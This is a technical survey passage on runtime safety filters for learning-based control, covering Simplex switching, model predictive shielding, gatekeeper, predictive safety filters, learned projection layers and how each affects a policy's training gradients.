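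Their experiments also used limits that a program can check from the current state and action, such as a cap on the sum of squared joint torques. When safety depends on later states, the checker has to look ahead. A vehicle moving towards a wall can't keep sampling actions until one passes, so it needs a safe action ready before the checker rejects the proposed one.

### Switching to a backup controller

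The Simplex architecture supplies that action by pairing an untrusted primary controller with a backup controller. A monitor tests the primary controller's proposed action, and a switch passes on either that action or the backup controller's. Hobbs and colleagues describe two forms.

In the explicit form, engineers compute a safe region before the system runs. From any state in this region, the backup controller must be able to keep the system inside it without violating a constraint. At each step, the filter predicts the next state under the proposed action. If that state is in the region, the filter executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the backup controller's action. For the vehicle, which can brake at 2 m/s², the region contains every state in which the stopping distance, the speed squared divided by 4, is no more than the distance to the wall. Full acceleration would take the vehicle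 out of this region, so the filter rejects that action.

The implicit form needs no formula for the region. The filter simulates the backup controller from the predicted next state and checks that the simulated path satisfies every constraint and ends in a backup set. A backup set is a usually small set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a ground vehicle, it can contain the states in which the vehicle is parked. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup set may contain safe circles in which it can loiter. For a spacecraft, the set can contain safe orbits.

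Large safe regions are hard to compute for complicated systems, and the methods that find them often leave out many safe states. Simulating one manoeuvre is usually feasible, and engineers can update the simulation when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. The two approaches work well together because a larger precomputed backup set shortens the simulation needed to reach it. Simulations test only a finite number of points along the path, so a careful designer tightens the constraints to cover the gaps between them.

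Rejecting a safe action can also cause problems. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system had three requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study to find an acceptable threshold, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then considered an automatic recovery nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

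The designer must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. An unlatched filter returns it as soon as a proposal passes. A latched filter continues the backup manoeuvre until a separate release condition holds, such as a collision-free course. If the filter is unlatched and the vehicle's policy proposes +2 every second, the executed accelerations are −2, +2, −2 and −2, and the vehicle stops at the wall. This switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. Engineers can reduce it by requiring a wider margin before control returns, or by blending the two controllers' outputs near the boundary.

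### Abrupt and gradual intervention

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching filters with optimization-based filters on a double integrator, a system whose controller chooses its acceleration, as the vehicle's does. In the simulation, the system starts at rest 1.75 units from an obstacle, and its acceleration can range from −1 to +1. The primary controller always proposes full acceleration towards the obstacle, and the filter makes ten decisions per unit of time.

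Both Simplex filters allowed full acceleration and then switched abruptly to full braking. According to the equations of motion, this switch happens about halfway to the obstacle, at a time of about 1.3. The optimization-based filters, which use control barrier functions, reduced the acceleration gradually and were slightly more conservative. The explicit and implicit versions of each method behaved almost identically, and all four filters kept the system in similar regions.

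The gradual response comes from the barrier term, not from optimization as such. With distance d and speed v, the safety margin is h = 2d − v². If a is the acceleration, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + a). Requiring this rate to be at least −p·h gives

a ≤ −1 + p·h/(2v).

With p = 1, this limit first affects the proposed acceleration at a time of about 0.66, half the time at which the Simplex filters intervene, and then falls smoothly towards −1 as the margin disappears. A much larger p would delay the intervention and make it nearly as abrupt as a switch. The vehicle's projection has no such term, so it goes straight from +0.745 to full braking.

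The methods differ more in what they require. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents a software library that includes all four. Its Simplex filters use the dynamics only to predict states, so a user can connect an external simulator that has no derivatives. The optimization-based filters need derivatives of the constraints and the rate of change of the state, split into a part that depends on the action and a part that does not. But the explicit optimization-based filter is the only one of the four that works without a backup controller.

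### Model predictive shielding

Computing a safe region in advance is especially difficult for a robot that will meet new arrangements of obstacles, because the state then has to describe the obstacles too. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, instead tests only the state that the robot is about to enter. The method is a version of the implicit Simplex filter and works as follows:

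1. Simulate one step of the learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. Return yes if the robot reaches an invariant set, where the backup policy is known to keep it safe, without first leaving the safe states.
4. Return no if it leaves the safe states or if the N steps run out.

The time this takes grows in proportion to N. If the computer runs out of time, the program can return no, because a rejection only hands control to the backup policy.

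Bastani divides the backup policy into two parts. A recovery policy tries to bring the robot to an equilibrium, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. If the robot is running, for example, the recovery policy slows it to a standstill and the equilibrium policy keeps it standing upright. The robot rarely has to stop completely, because the learned policy takes over again as soon as one of its proposed actions passes the check.

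The recovery policy may be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the simulation tests what it would do from each new state. A bad recovery policy leads to more rejections, not to unsafe approvals. The equilibrium policy needs more care because some equilibria are unstable. For example, the slightest push topples a pole balanced upright on a cart. For such systems, Bastani uses a linear feedback controller and computes a region around the equilibrium in which the controller provably works. That proof assumes polynomial dynamics, so for other systems Bastani uses a local polynomial approximation and gives up the formal guarantee.

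The method needs only a simulator, a backup policy and a test for the invariant set. It requires no optimizer while the robot runs.

### Why the system stays safe

The guarantee for all of these look-ahead filters is a proof by induction that the safeguard has a safe plan at every step. A plan is safe if following it from the current state would satisfy every constraint at all later times.

The safeguard is assumed to have a safe plan at the start. Suppose it has one at step k, and the policy proposes an action u. The safeguard predicts the state that u would produce and looks for a safe plan from there. If it finds one, it executes u and has that plan available at the next state. If it doesn't, it executes the first action of the plan from step k, and the rest of that plan is still safe from the next state. Either way, the safeguard has a safe plan at step k + 1. Every state the system visits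 is therefore the start of a safe plan, so no state violates a constraint.

A safe plan has to satisfy its constraints forever, but a computer can only check a finite part of it. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that checking a finite part is enough if that part ends in a backup set. Every state in this set satisfies the constraints, and the backup controller keeps the system there from then on.

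The argument holds regardless of how good the learned policy is. The search for a new plan can also fail safely, because the old plan remains available. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even the program that generates backup plans can therefore be a black box, such as a neural network, as long as a monitor checks each plan before the system relies on it.

The argument does make other assumptions:

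- The system must start with a safe plan. Bastani ensures this by starting the robot in the invariant set.
- The model must predict the effect of each action correctly, or at least bound the error.
- The safeguard must know the current state and the constraints that will apply along the plan, including where moving obstacles can go.
- The backup controller must really keep the system in the backup set with the actuators it has.
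- The check must finish before the action is due, or count as a rejection.

If disturbances affect the system, simulating one path is not enough, and the safeguard has to check every state the system might reach. For random dynamics, *robust model predictive shielding* combines a robust planner with random sampling and guarantees recovery only with a certain probability, according to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025).

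### Choosing when to switch

Model predictive shielding can reject a policy that would have stayed safe, because it always tests a switch to the backup after one step. Suppose a car is driving in a clear lane and its backup manoeuvre is to move two lanes over. Another car in the middle lane will soon block this manoeuvre for a few seconds. Shielding starts the lane change while it is still possible, although the car could have driven on until the manoeuvre became possible again.

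A method called gatekeeper avoids this by treating the switching time as a variable. It simulates running the learned policy for a time T and then the backup, for many values of T up to some horizon. In the version that Kim and colleagues compare, it selects the largest T for which the whole path is safe and ends in the backup set. The system then commits to that path. If a later search finds no valid path, the system continues along the committed one. That path may still contain several seconds of the learned policy before the backup begins, so a rejection doesn't always change the system's behaviour immediately.

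Like shielding, gatekeeper can work with only a simulator, because it searches over one number. However, it has to simulate the learned policy for longer, so it depends more on predictions of that policy's surroundings. Agrawal and Panagou also bound how far the result can be from the best safe path, using a penalty for departing from the original plan. This penalty is zero before the switch, so the penalty after the switch is an upper limit on how much a full trajectory optimizer could have reduced the total. An operator can compute this limit while the system runs.

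Kim and colleagues show that shielding is the special case in which gatekeeper tries only one value of T, a single update interval. Gatekeeper accepts anything that shielding accepts if its search includes that value. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot had to travel down a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to hide in a side pocket. With shielding, the robot retreated whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid during the first pass, left when it could still switch to the backup later, and reached the goal.

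| Share of time the original controller stayed in charge | Corridor | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 100% |

These averages come from only five trials per task, and Panagou, who co-wrote the comparison, also helped develop gatekeeper. However, the inclusion result is proven, and the corridor example shows that the extra freedom can determine whether a robot finishes its task. The advantage shrinks if the horizon is too short or the search tries too few switching times. Gatekeeper also cannot make up for a poor backup policy, because every path it accepts must end with that policy.

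### Optimizing the backup plan

Shielding and gatekeeper both rely on a backup manoeuvre that someone has supplied. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let an optimizer find one. At each step their predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of N actions a₀, a₁, …, that minimizes

‖u − a₀‖

subject to four conditions: the planned states follow the model from the current state, all states and actions stay within their limits, the plan stays where the model is reliable, and the last state lies in a terminal safe set. This terminal set has the same role as the backup set. The filter executes only a₀ and solves the problem again at the next step.

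If some safe plan begins with the proposed action, then a₀ = u and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter executes the closest first action that has a safe continuation, so it both checks and corrects the action. For the vehicle, it would allow some gentle acceleration, much as the projection does, whereas shielding would brake fully. The other N − 1 actions in the plan serve only to show that a safe continuation exists.

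If the full problem has no solution at some later step, the filter solves a version with N − 1 steps. This shorter problem has a solution if the model is correct, because the rest of the previous plan satisfies all its conditions. If the full problem still has no solution at the next step, the filter plans N − 2 steps, and so on. By the same induction argument as before, the system is in the terminal set after N steps, where a known safe controller takes over.

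Wabersich and Zeilinger also give a version for an uncertain model learned from data. It plans around the expected path and sets tighter limits for later steps, to leave room for possible errors that grow over time. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability. Their later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), adds a recovery mechanism because even minor departures from the model's assumptions can make the original filter fail.

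A predictive safety filter can find manoeuvres that a fixed backup policy would miss, so it may accept more actions. But it needs the model and constraints in a form that an optimizer can handle, and for nonlinear systems the optimization problem is usually nonconvex. Agrawal and Panagou say that solvers for such problems can be slow or fail without warning. A stored plan protects the system when the solver reports failure, but not if the solver is still running when the next action is due.

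A checker that returns only yes or no can still rely on an optimizer, so the distinction between a simulator and an optimizer is not always sharp. Hobbs and colleagues describe a Simplex filter for a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another. The filter's backup controller solves an optimization problem to find a path to a safe orbit, and the filter accepts a proposed action if the problem has a solution from the resulting state.

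### Learned recovery policies

Some methods learn both the recovery behaviour and when to use it. One is Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021. Hung and colleagues say it uses learned recovery zones so that a system that has strayed beyond safe limits can return to a safe state on its own. They group it with methods that can greatly reduce unsafe behaviour but cannot guarantee that every action is safe.

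The safety guarantee can hold even when the recovery policy is learned. Bastani's recovery policy can be a neural network, but a simulation confirms that it works from the next state before the robot goes there. If a learned estimate replaces the simulation, the inductive safety proof fails, because the safeguard may accept an action that leaves the robot without a safe plan.

*RECREG* (2026) trains two policies at the same time, one to earn reward and a backup to avoid violations. The backup policy defines a set of states from which the probability of a violation should be acceptably low, and a shield lets the reward policy act only while the system is in the current estimate of that set. The estimated set grows as the backup policy improves. Early in training the estimate can be wrong, and the shield can let an unsafe action through.

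## Which constraints can each method handle?

A black-box checker can handle more kinds of constraint than a projection because it only has to test one action at a time, whereas a projection has to search among all the allowed actions. The main exception is an exact equality, which is easy to satisfy by projection but hard to satisfy by random resampling.

| Constraint | Black-box checker | Projection or differentiable layer |
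|---|---|---|
| Linear or convex limit | Works | Works, with a single closest action |
| Exact equality | Random draws fail unless the designer allows a tolerance or removes a variable | Works if the equality is linear |
| Non-convex or disconnected set | Works for any shape | Needs integer variables or a convex subset, and corrections can jump |
| Discrete actions | Tests each option | Has no natural distance or derivative |
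| Rule over time | Works if the state includes a memory of past events | Works if a monitor turns the rule into a limit on the current action |
| Simulator or legacy program | Works directly | Needs a learned substitute |

### Linear and convex limits

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The power limit on the two motors gives a convex set, as do most limits on speed and torque. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the set of safe actions is convex because the safe action closest to the proposed one is then unique. If two safe actions were equally close, the point halfway between them would also be safe, and it would be closer than either.

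A curved convex limit, such as a cap on the sum of squared torques, does not fit into a quadratic program, but cvxpylayers can handle it as a cone program. Another option is to fit a flat-sided shape inside the curved one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) replaced the ball of allowed velocities with a zonotope inside it for a drone whose commanded velocity could not exceed 5 m/s in any direction.

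### Exact equalities

If the two motors must use exactly one unit of power between them, so that a₁ + a₂ = 1, the allowed actions form a line, which has no area. A draw from a continuous probability distribution lands exactly on the line with probability zero, so a program that keeps resampling would never finish. Allowing a tolerance helps, but a smaller tolerance requires more draws. If each component is uniform between 0 and 1, getting a total within 0.01 of the target takes about 50 draws on average, and getting within 0.001 takes about 500. Satisfying two independent equalities of this kind, each within 0.001, would take about 250,000.

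Projecting onto the equality constraint moves (1, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3), as it did for the inequality. It also moves (0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), whereas the inequality would have left that point unchanged. The equality is active for every proposal, so the Jacobian is always I − nnᵀ, which removes the gradient along n. This does no harm because no two allowed actions differ in that direction.

The ray mask fails on an equality constraint such as a₁ + a₂ = 1. If the mask's centre is on this line and the proposed action is not, the ray from the centre towards the proposal leaves the allowed set immediately, so the mask returns the centre. The simplest remedy for any method is to remove a variable, so that the policy outputs only a₁ and the program sets a₂ = 1 − a₁. A checker can then test any remaining inequalities. A curved equality, such as keeping a robot's hand on the surface of a sphere, is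 harder for a projection because the allowed set is not convex.

### Non-convex and disconnected sets

Suppose a car can steer between −0.3 and +0.3 radians, but an obstacle straight ahead rules out every angle between −0.1 and +0.1, so the safe angles form two separate intervals. This doesn't affect a checker, but a projection turns +0.01 into +0.1 and −0.01 into −0.1. At exactly 0, the two answers are equally close, and the solver may return either one arbitrarily. If small measurement errors flip the answer from one step to the next, the car swerves left and right while approaching the obstacle.

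The derivative of the correction is zero on both sides of the jump, so the gradient contains no information about it, even if passing on the left would earn much more reward than passing on the right.

Making the safeguard continuous would not solve this. If it leaves the safe angles −0.2 and +0.2 unchanged, its output must pass through 0, which is unsafe, as the proposal moves from −0.2 to +0.2. A continuous safeguard must therefore change every action in one of the two safe intervals or sometimes violate the constraint. A safe action set with a hole in the middle causes the same problem. Differentiable layers also have this problem because every differentiable function is continuous.

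Kochdumper and colleagues search every piece of the safe set and accept that the chosen action can jump from one piece to another. Their safeguard computes the states that the system could reach under every available action, and keeps track of which actions lead to which states. Each obstacle is a convex shape with flat faces, so a state is outside it if the state lies beyond at least one face. The safeguard encodes this condition in a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each face has a variable that must be 0 or 1, and exactly one of these variables equals 1 for each possible collision. Solving the program finds the closest safe action on any side of the obstacles, but can take very long in the worst case.

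In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, a learned driving controller collided 10 times without this safeguard and never with it. It also reached its goal in 96.25% of scenarios with the safeguard, up from 95.35% without it. Solving the program took 0.043 seconds on average. For a simulated drone with a convex safe region, the program needed no integer variables and took 0.004 seconds to solve. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the shorter solving time mainly to convexity, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

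They also compared their optimizer with an earlier safeguard that searches by random sampling. Both corrected the same trained policy as it flew a drone through 100 randomly generated tunnels. The average correction was 1.13 m/s with the optimizer and 1.22 m/s with sampling. The gain is modest, but the action had only three components, which favours sampling.

The basic version guarantees safety only up to its planning horizon, which was 0.8 seconds in the driving test. A longer guarantee requires a backup set or a fail-safe planner.

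### Fitting a convex set inside the real one

Layers usually avoid integer variables by keeping only a convex part of the safe action set. For the car, the designer could keep the interval from +0.1 to +0.3. Each proposal then has one closest allowed action, but the car can no longer pass on the left. If the policy proposes −0.2, the layer changes it to +0.1 even though −0.2 is safe. The designer could instead let the layer pick the interval nearest the proposal, but then its output would again jump between intervals.

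The shape used to approximate the safe action set can exclude more safe actions. Zonotopes are popular because a computer can store, shift and add them with little memory and computation, but they are symmetric and can fit a safe action set poorly. Suppose two motors share a power supply, neither can receive negative power, and their total cannot exceed 1. The safe action set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The largest zonotope inside it is a hexagon that covers only two thirds of its area. The hexagon leaves out all three corners, so neither motor can receive more than two thirds of the supply, even when the other is off. Walter and colleagues list this symmetry as a limitation of their safeguards.

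A limit on states needs another step. A robust control invariant set is a set of states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set, whatever disturbance occurs within known bounds. Walter and colleagues compute such a set S in advance for their pendulum and drone. At each time step, they then approximate the dynamics near the current state by a linear function of the action, plus a zonotope W that covers the disturbance and the approximation error:

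next state ∈ Ma + c + W.

An action is safe if every possible next state lies in S. If S is a zonotope, the safe actions provably form a convex set.

For example, suppose the state must stay between −1 and +1, and the next state is 0.5a + 0.7 plus an error of at most 0.2. The predicted state, 0.5a + 0.7, must not exceed 0.8, so a can be at most +0.2. If the linear approximation were worse and the error bound rose to 0.4, a could be at most −0.2. The larger bound would exclude every action between −0.2 and +0.2, even if those actions were safe on the real system.

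The test for whether one zonotope fits inside another can exclude further actions. An exact test is computationally hard, so Walter and colleagues use a linear condition that guarantees a fit but misses some zonotopes that do fit.

Kochdumper and colleagues identify four reasons why their own safeguard can miss safe actions:

- It encloses the reachable states in a set that is larger than the true one.
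- It computes the approximation error over all available actions together, so every action carries the error bound of the worst one.
- It pushes every face of an obstacle outwards to allow for uncertainty, which enlarges the obstacle more than necessary.
- It fixes the form of the plan in advance, for example by holding the action constant, and so excludes other plans.

More computation can make all four losses as small as desired. A checker that encloses reachable states has some of the same losses, but it can compute the error for the one action it is testing, and it does not need to make the safe action set convex. If a layer's approximations exclude too much, its optimization problem may have no solution even though a safe action exists.

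The ray mask can handle some non-convex sets because it only requires the set to be star-shaped, meaning that the straight line from the centre to every other point stays inside the set. An L-shaped set is star-shaped if the centre is in the corner where its two arms meet. The car's two intervals don't form a star-shaped set, because every line between them crosses unsafe angles.

### Discrete actions and rules over time

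Some policies choose from a list of actions, such as keeping to the lane, changing lanes or braking. A checker can test each action and remove those that fail. This is easy for a short list, but ten on/off switches give 1,024 combinations to test. A projection needs a distance between actions, and braking is not obviously closer to a left lane change than to a right one. Walter and colleagues note that differentiable maps from unsafe to safe actions exist only for continuous action spaces.

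Gradients can still reach a policy that assigns a probability to each option. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the checker rejects the third option. Masking sets its probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.8, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. These new probabilities vary smoothly with the network's scores for the two remaining options, but the rejected option's score receives no gradient.

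Other rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a pump that has just switched off may have to stay off for three time steps, so the designer adds a timer to the state. A checker can then read the timer, and a projection can enforce the rule if a monitor sets the pump's upper limit to zero until the timer runs out. Both methods also need to look ahead, because switching the pump off is safe only if the tank can do without it for three steps.

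Engineers often write rules about behavior over time in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A rule that offers a choice, such as reaching either of two charging stations within ten steps, can split the allowed plans into separate groups. An optimizer then needs integer variables, whereas a checker only has to test whether a given plan satisfies the rule. Kochdumper and colleagues note that some constrained training methods accept complex temporal logic rules without a model of the system, but cannot guarantee that the policy will obey them.

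### Constraints that exist only as a program

A constraint may exist only as a simulator or old software. A checker can run that program directly, but a yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient. For the vehicle approaching the wall, the program rejects both +2 and +1.9 without indicating that +1.9 is closer to being safe. To get a gradient, designers fit a substitute whose output changes smoothly with the action.

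### Discriminating hyperplanes

Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, learn one linear limit on the action for each state. A neural network takes the state s and outputs a vector w(s) and a number b(s). The filter then executes the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

w(s)ᵀa ≥ b(s).

The boundary of this limit is the discriminating hyperplane, which is a threshold if the action has one component and a line if it has two. The constraint from a control barrier function is a special case in which w and b come from known equations.

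Lavanakul and colleagues train on yes-or-no safety labels. They start with a set of states in which some controller can keep the system indefinitely. They sample states from this set, apply random actions to each for a short lookahead time, and label an action safe if the system is still in the set afterwards. For an inverted pendulum, they used 10,000 states at a time, with 300 actions for each. A misclassified action adds |wᵀa − b| to the training loss, weighted ten times more heavily for accepting an unsafe action than for rejecting a safe one.

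With a lookahead of one second, the vehicle's labels change from safe to unsafe at a = +0.745. A perfect network would output w = −1 and b = −0.745, which is equivalent to the limit a ≤ +0.745. For the car with an obstacle straight ahead, a single linear limit can allow steering left or steering right, but not both.

If the designer has no suitable set of states, the network can learn the limits by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward for avoiding violations. Lavanakul and colleagues tested both versions on a cart that balances a pole and must stay within 0.5 units of the centre. They trained a separate policy for each of three tasks and used the same filter for all three. The supervised filter had no violations. The filter trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, a training method that adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns.

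The results were weaker for a simulated running robot with six action components. The researchers had no safe set for producing labels, so they used only the reinforcement learning version. It violated constraints about as often as PPO-Lagrangian. One difficulty was that the task policy took the robot into states unlike those the filter was trained on.

Lavanakul and colleagues proved that a valid hyperplane keeps a control-affine system in the safe set indefinitely, but their proof does not show that the network's hyperplane is valid. They add a small margin to b to allow for errors, but chose its size by hand. The set used for labelling can also be a weak point. For the cart, they designed it by hand and tested it with random simulations, which are weaker evidence than a proof.

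### Reachability from data, with a differentiable collision check

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) fit a model of the robot's motion instead of learning which actions are safe. Their method, BRSL, starts with 500 time steps of data from random commands in an empty environment. For each action in the plan, it fits a linear model to these data by least squares. It then widens the prediction to cover the model's errors on the data, noise up to its known bound, and whatever might happen between data points, which gives a zonotope of possible next states.

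BRSL solves a linear program to check whether such a zonotope overlaps an obstacle. The coefficients of a zonotope's direction vectors normally range from −1 to 1. The program finds the smallest v for which the zonotope and the obstacle would share a point if the coefficients could range from −v to v. The two overlap exactly when v ≤ 1.

Suppose a robot's possible positions in a corridor are 4.2 ± 1 m and an obstacle occupies 6 ± 1 m. If both half-widths are multiplied by v, the sets first touch when 4.2 + v = 6 − v, which gives v = 0.9. A collision is possible because v is below 1. Moving the predicted position back by one metre would raise v by 0.5. BRSL calculates such derivatives through the linear program and the fitted model, then adjusts the planned actions by gradient steps until v exceeds 1. It uses the gradient only to correct the plan, while the policy receives a penalty for proposing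 an unsafe action.

In simulation, a small wheeled robot and a drone had no collisions with BRSL. Without a safeguard, the collision rates were 48% for the wheeled robot and 59% for the drone. BRSL also raised the share of runs that reached the goal, from 42% to 57% for the wheeled robot and from 54% to 76% for the drone. In a third test, a six-rotor drone flying in wind had no collisions with BRSL and a 7% collision rate with Dalal and colleagues' linear safety layer.

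BRSL retains a formal guarantee even though the robot's dynamics are unknown. The proof uses the usual induction argument with plans that end in a stop. It assumes that the robot can brake to a stop, senses static obstacles perfectly, and behaves as it did during data collection. It also needs an upper bound on how quickly the dynamics can change between data points. Selim and colleagues estimate that bound from the data. They found experimentally that 500 steps were enough, but did not prove it. The amount of data needed for the estimate grows rapidly with the number of state and action components.

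### Unrolled corrections on a learned cost critic

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang et al.) presents the Unrolling Safety Layer, which requires neither a safe set nor a model of the robot. The layer learns from a signal that equals 1 when a step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. A cost critic network, Q_c(s, a), estimates the discounted sum of these signals after an action, and the aim is to keep this estimate below 0.1. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, an action certain to cause a violation within the next 229 steps would have a true cost above that threshold.

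They first train the policy to maximize the estimated return minus a penalty,

5 · max(0, Q_c − 0.1).

The layer then corrects the policy's output with up to 20 gradient steps, each in the direction that most reduces the estimated cost. Each step changes each component by at most 0.05, and the corrections stop when the estimate falls below the threshold. This fixed sequence of differentiable steps, called "unrolling", replaces an exact projection.

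One test involved a four-legged robot that earned more reward by running faster but had to stay below 1.5 m/s:

| Controller | Share of steps above the speed limit |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained policy | 95.34% |
| Gradient corrections only | 38.87% |
| Linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues | 12.73% |
| Penalty-trained policy only | 5.05% |
| Penalty-trained policy with corrections | 0.63% |

The corrections work best when the proposed action is already nearly safe. The full method had the lowest violation rate in five of six tasks, though this sometimes reduced performance. In a navigation task, it had a violation rate of 1.49%, compared with 5.17% for the linear layer, but earned less than half the reward.

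This method gives no hard guarantee of safety, because the critic can be wrong about which actions are safe, and the gradient steps may not reach an action that the critic rates as safe. The learner also has to violate constraints before the critic can learn to predict violations.

### A network that learns the projection

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to make the correction in a single calculation. It starts from a harm function h(s), which is positive when the system is violating a constraint and grows with the severity of the violation. A safety critic Q(s, a) estimates the highest harm that will occur after an action if the best possible actions follow it. An estimate of zero or below means that the system should be able to avoid any violation. A cost critic instead adds up violations over time.

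The filter network takes the state and the proposed action u, and outputs an executed action a. Its training minimizes

‖a − u‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ),

where δ is a small safety margin and λ increases during training. The first term keeps the correction small, while the second pushes the estimated harm below −δ. The policy trains with the filter in place, using only the task reward and no gradient through the filter.

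The same formula also applies to states where a violation is unavoidable. An ordinary projection has no solution in these states, but FAITH's loss favours the action with the least predicted harm. If the filter minimized its loss perfectly, the predicted harm of its chosen action would exceed the lowest achievable value by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions. With a single action component between −1 and +1 and λ = 100, the excess would be at most 0.04.

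The main test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. With FAITH, 99.95% of 4,096 runs were safe (all but about two), compared with 80.37% without a filter. The robot kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. A conventional barrier function, based on a simplified model of the robot's motion, was nearly as safe at 99.71% and earned almost the same reward.

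In a harder test, each run began with a push to the robot. FAITH kept 85.45% of runs safe, compared with 84.52% for the safest barrier function, and the robot learned to fall away from the protected area when it could not stay upright. A search through 1,025 random actions using the same critic was 18 times slower than FAITH. On a simulated car task, the search kept 96.88% of runs safe, compared with 100% for FAITH.

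Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that a perfect filter would let the policy reach the best performance consistent with safety. They say the trained filter does not have this guarantee, because both the critic and the correction are approximate. In the steering example, the filter is also limited because standard neural networks are continuous functions. If it leaves safe steering angles on both sides of an obstacle unchanged, it must change some other proposed angles into ones that cause a collision.

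### Keeping the original checker as a final test

A learned substitute does not have to replace the program it imitates. The safeguard can combine the two:

1. Run the original checker on the proposed action, and execute the action if it passes.
2. Otherwise, use the substitute to find a correction.
3. Run the checker on the corrected action, and execute it if it passes.
4. Otherwise, hand control to the fallback controller.

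As with Bastani's learned recovery policy, errors in the substitute then lead to more rejections, not to unsafe approvals.

Suppose a network has learned that the vehicle's largest safe acceleration is +0.8 instead of +0.745. When the policy proposes +2, the network corrects it to +0.8. The checker calculates that the vehicle would need 10.16 m to stop, rejects the correction and applies full braking. If the network had learned +0.7 instead, the vehicle would need 9.87 m and the correction would pass. It therefore makes sense to train the network to be slightly cautious. The first test reduces how much this caution restricts the policy, because it passes a safe proposal of +0.72 unchanged even though that exceeds the network's limit.

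Kochdumper and colleagues suggest a similar order, applying their simplified constraints only after a proposal has failed the exact ones. BRSL already runs a final test after its gradient steps, checking the whole plan for collisions again and confirming that it ends with the robot at a standstill. Discriminating hyperplanes could include a final test too, because the program that produced the training labels can also test a corrected action.

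A final test is more difficult for the Unrolling Safety Layer and FAITH, which learn from the consequences of actions and may have no program that can predict them. FAITH's harm function measures only the current state, so the test would also need a simulator and a backup policy. The humanoid learned in a simulator, but to use that simulator for tests on the real robot, each test would have to finish within the 0.02 seconds between decisions.

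## What does each method do to the learner's training signal?

A safeguard determines which action the system executes, and therefore which results the learning algorithm learns from. A projection maps many different proposed actions to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing.

The total power of the two motors, a₁ + a₂, cannot exceed 1. If the policy proposes (1, 1), (0.8, 0.8), or (0.6, 0.6), the projection maps it to the same executed action, (0.5, 0.5), because all three lie on the line perpendicular to the boundary at that point. They therefore produce the same next state and reward, although (0.6, 0.6) is much closer to being safe than (1, 1).

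More proposals map to the same safe action at a corner than at a point on an edge. If neither motor can receive negative power, the safe action set has a corner at (1, 0), and a wedge of proposals maps to it, including (1.5, 0), (1.2, 0.1) and (1.3, −0.2).

### A flat critic or a missing direction

If the safeguard is in the environment, the critic estimates the return that follows each proposal, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Aliased proposals share both, so a perfect critic gives (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 1) the same value. The critic is flat along the line between them, and a policy that follows its gradient gets no information in that direction.

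If the safeguard is in the policy, the critic only evaluates executed actions, so it can have a useful gradient at (0.5, 0.5). The algorithm then passes that gradient back through the projection, which can remove part or all of it. The projection's Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (1, 1) into (0, 0).

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. Their simplest example is a network with a single output that must not be negative. Projection replaces every negative output with zero, so small changes to a negative output have no effect. The vehicle approaching the wall likewise loses its whole gradient once the proposal exceeds +0.745.

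Losing the gradient (1, 1) does no harm, because it would increase power to both motors, which the limit forbids. But the projection also removes the gradient (−1, −1), which would reduce power to both. The executed action can move that way only after the proposal has moved from (1, 1) back to the boundary, and no small step along that path changes the return. Similarly, a vehicle policy that proposes +2 gets a zero gradient even when coasting would earn more. Zero is the correct derivative in these cases, so more accurate differentiation cannot fix the problem.

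With perfect critics, the two arrangements would give a deterministic policy the same gradient. When the safeguard is in the environment, the critic equals the other arrangement's critic applied to the projected action, so by the chain rule its slope already contains the projection's Jacobian. Because real critics are imperfect, Markgraf and colleagues argue for putting the safeguard in the environment. A network fitted to noisy data is rarely exactly flat, and its remaining slope may lead the policy back towards the safe set, whereas a Jacobian computed from the constraints always removes the gradient in that direction.

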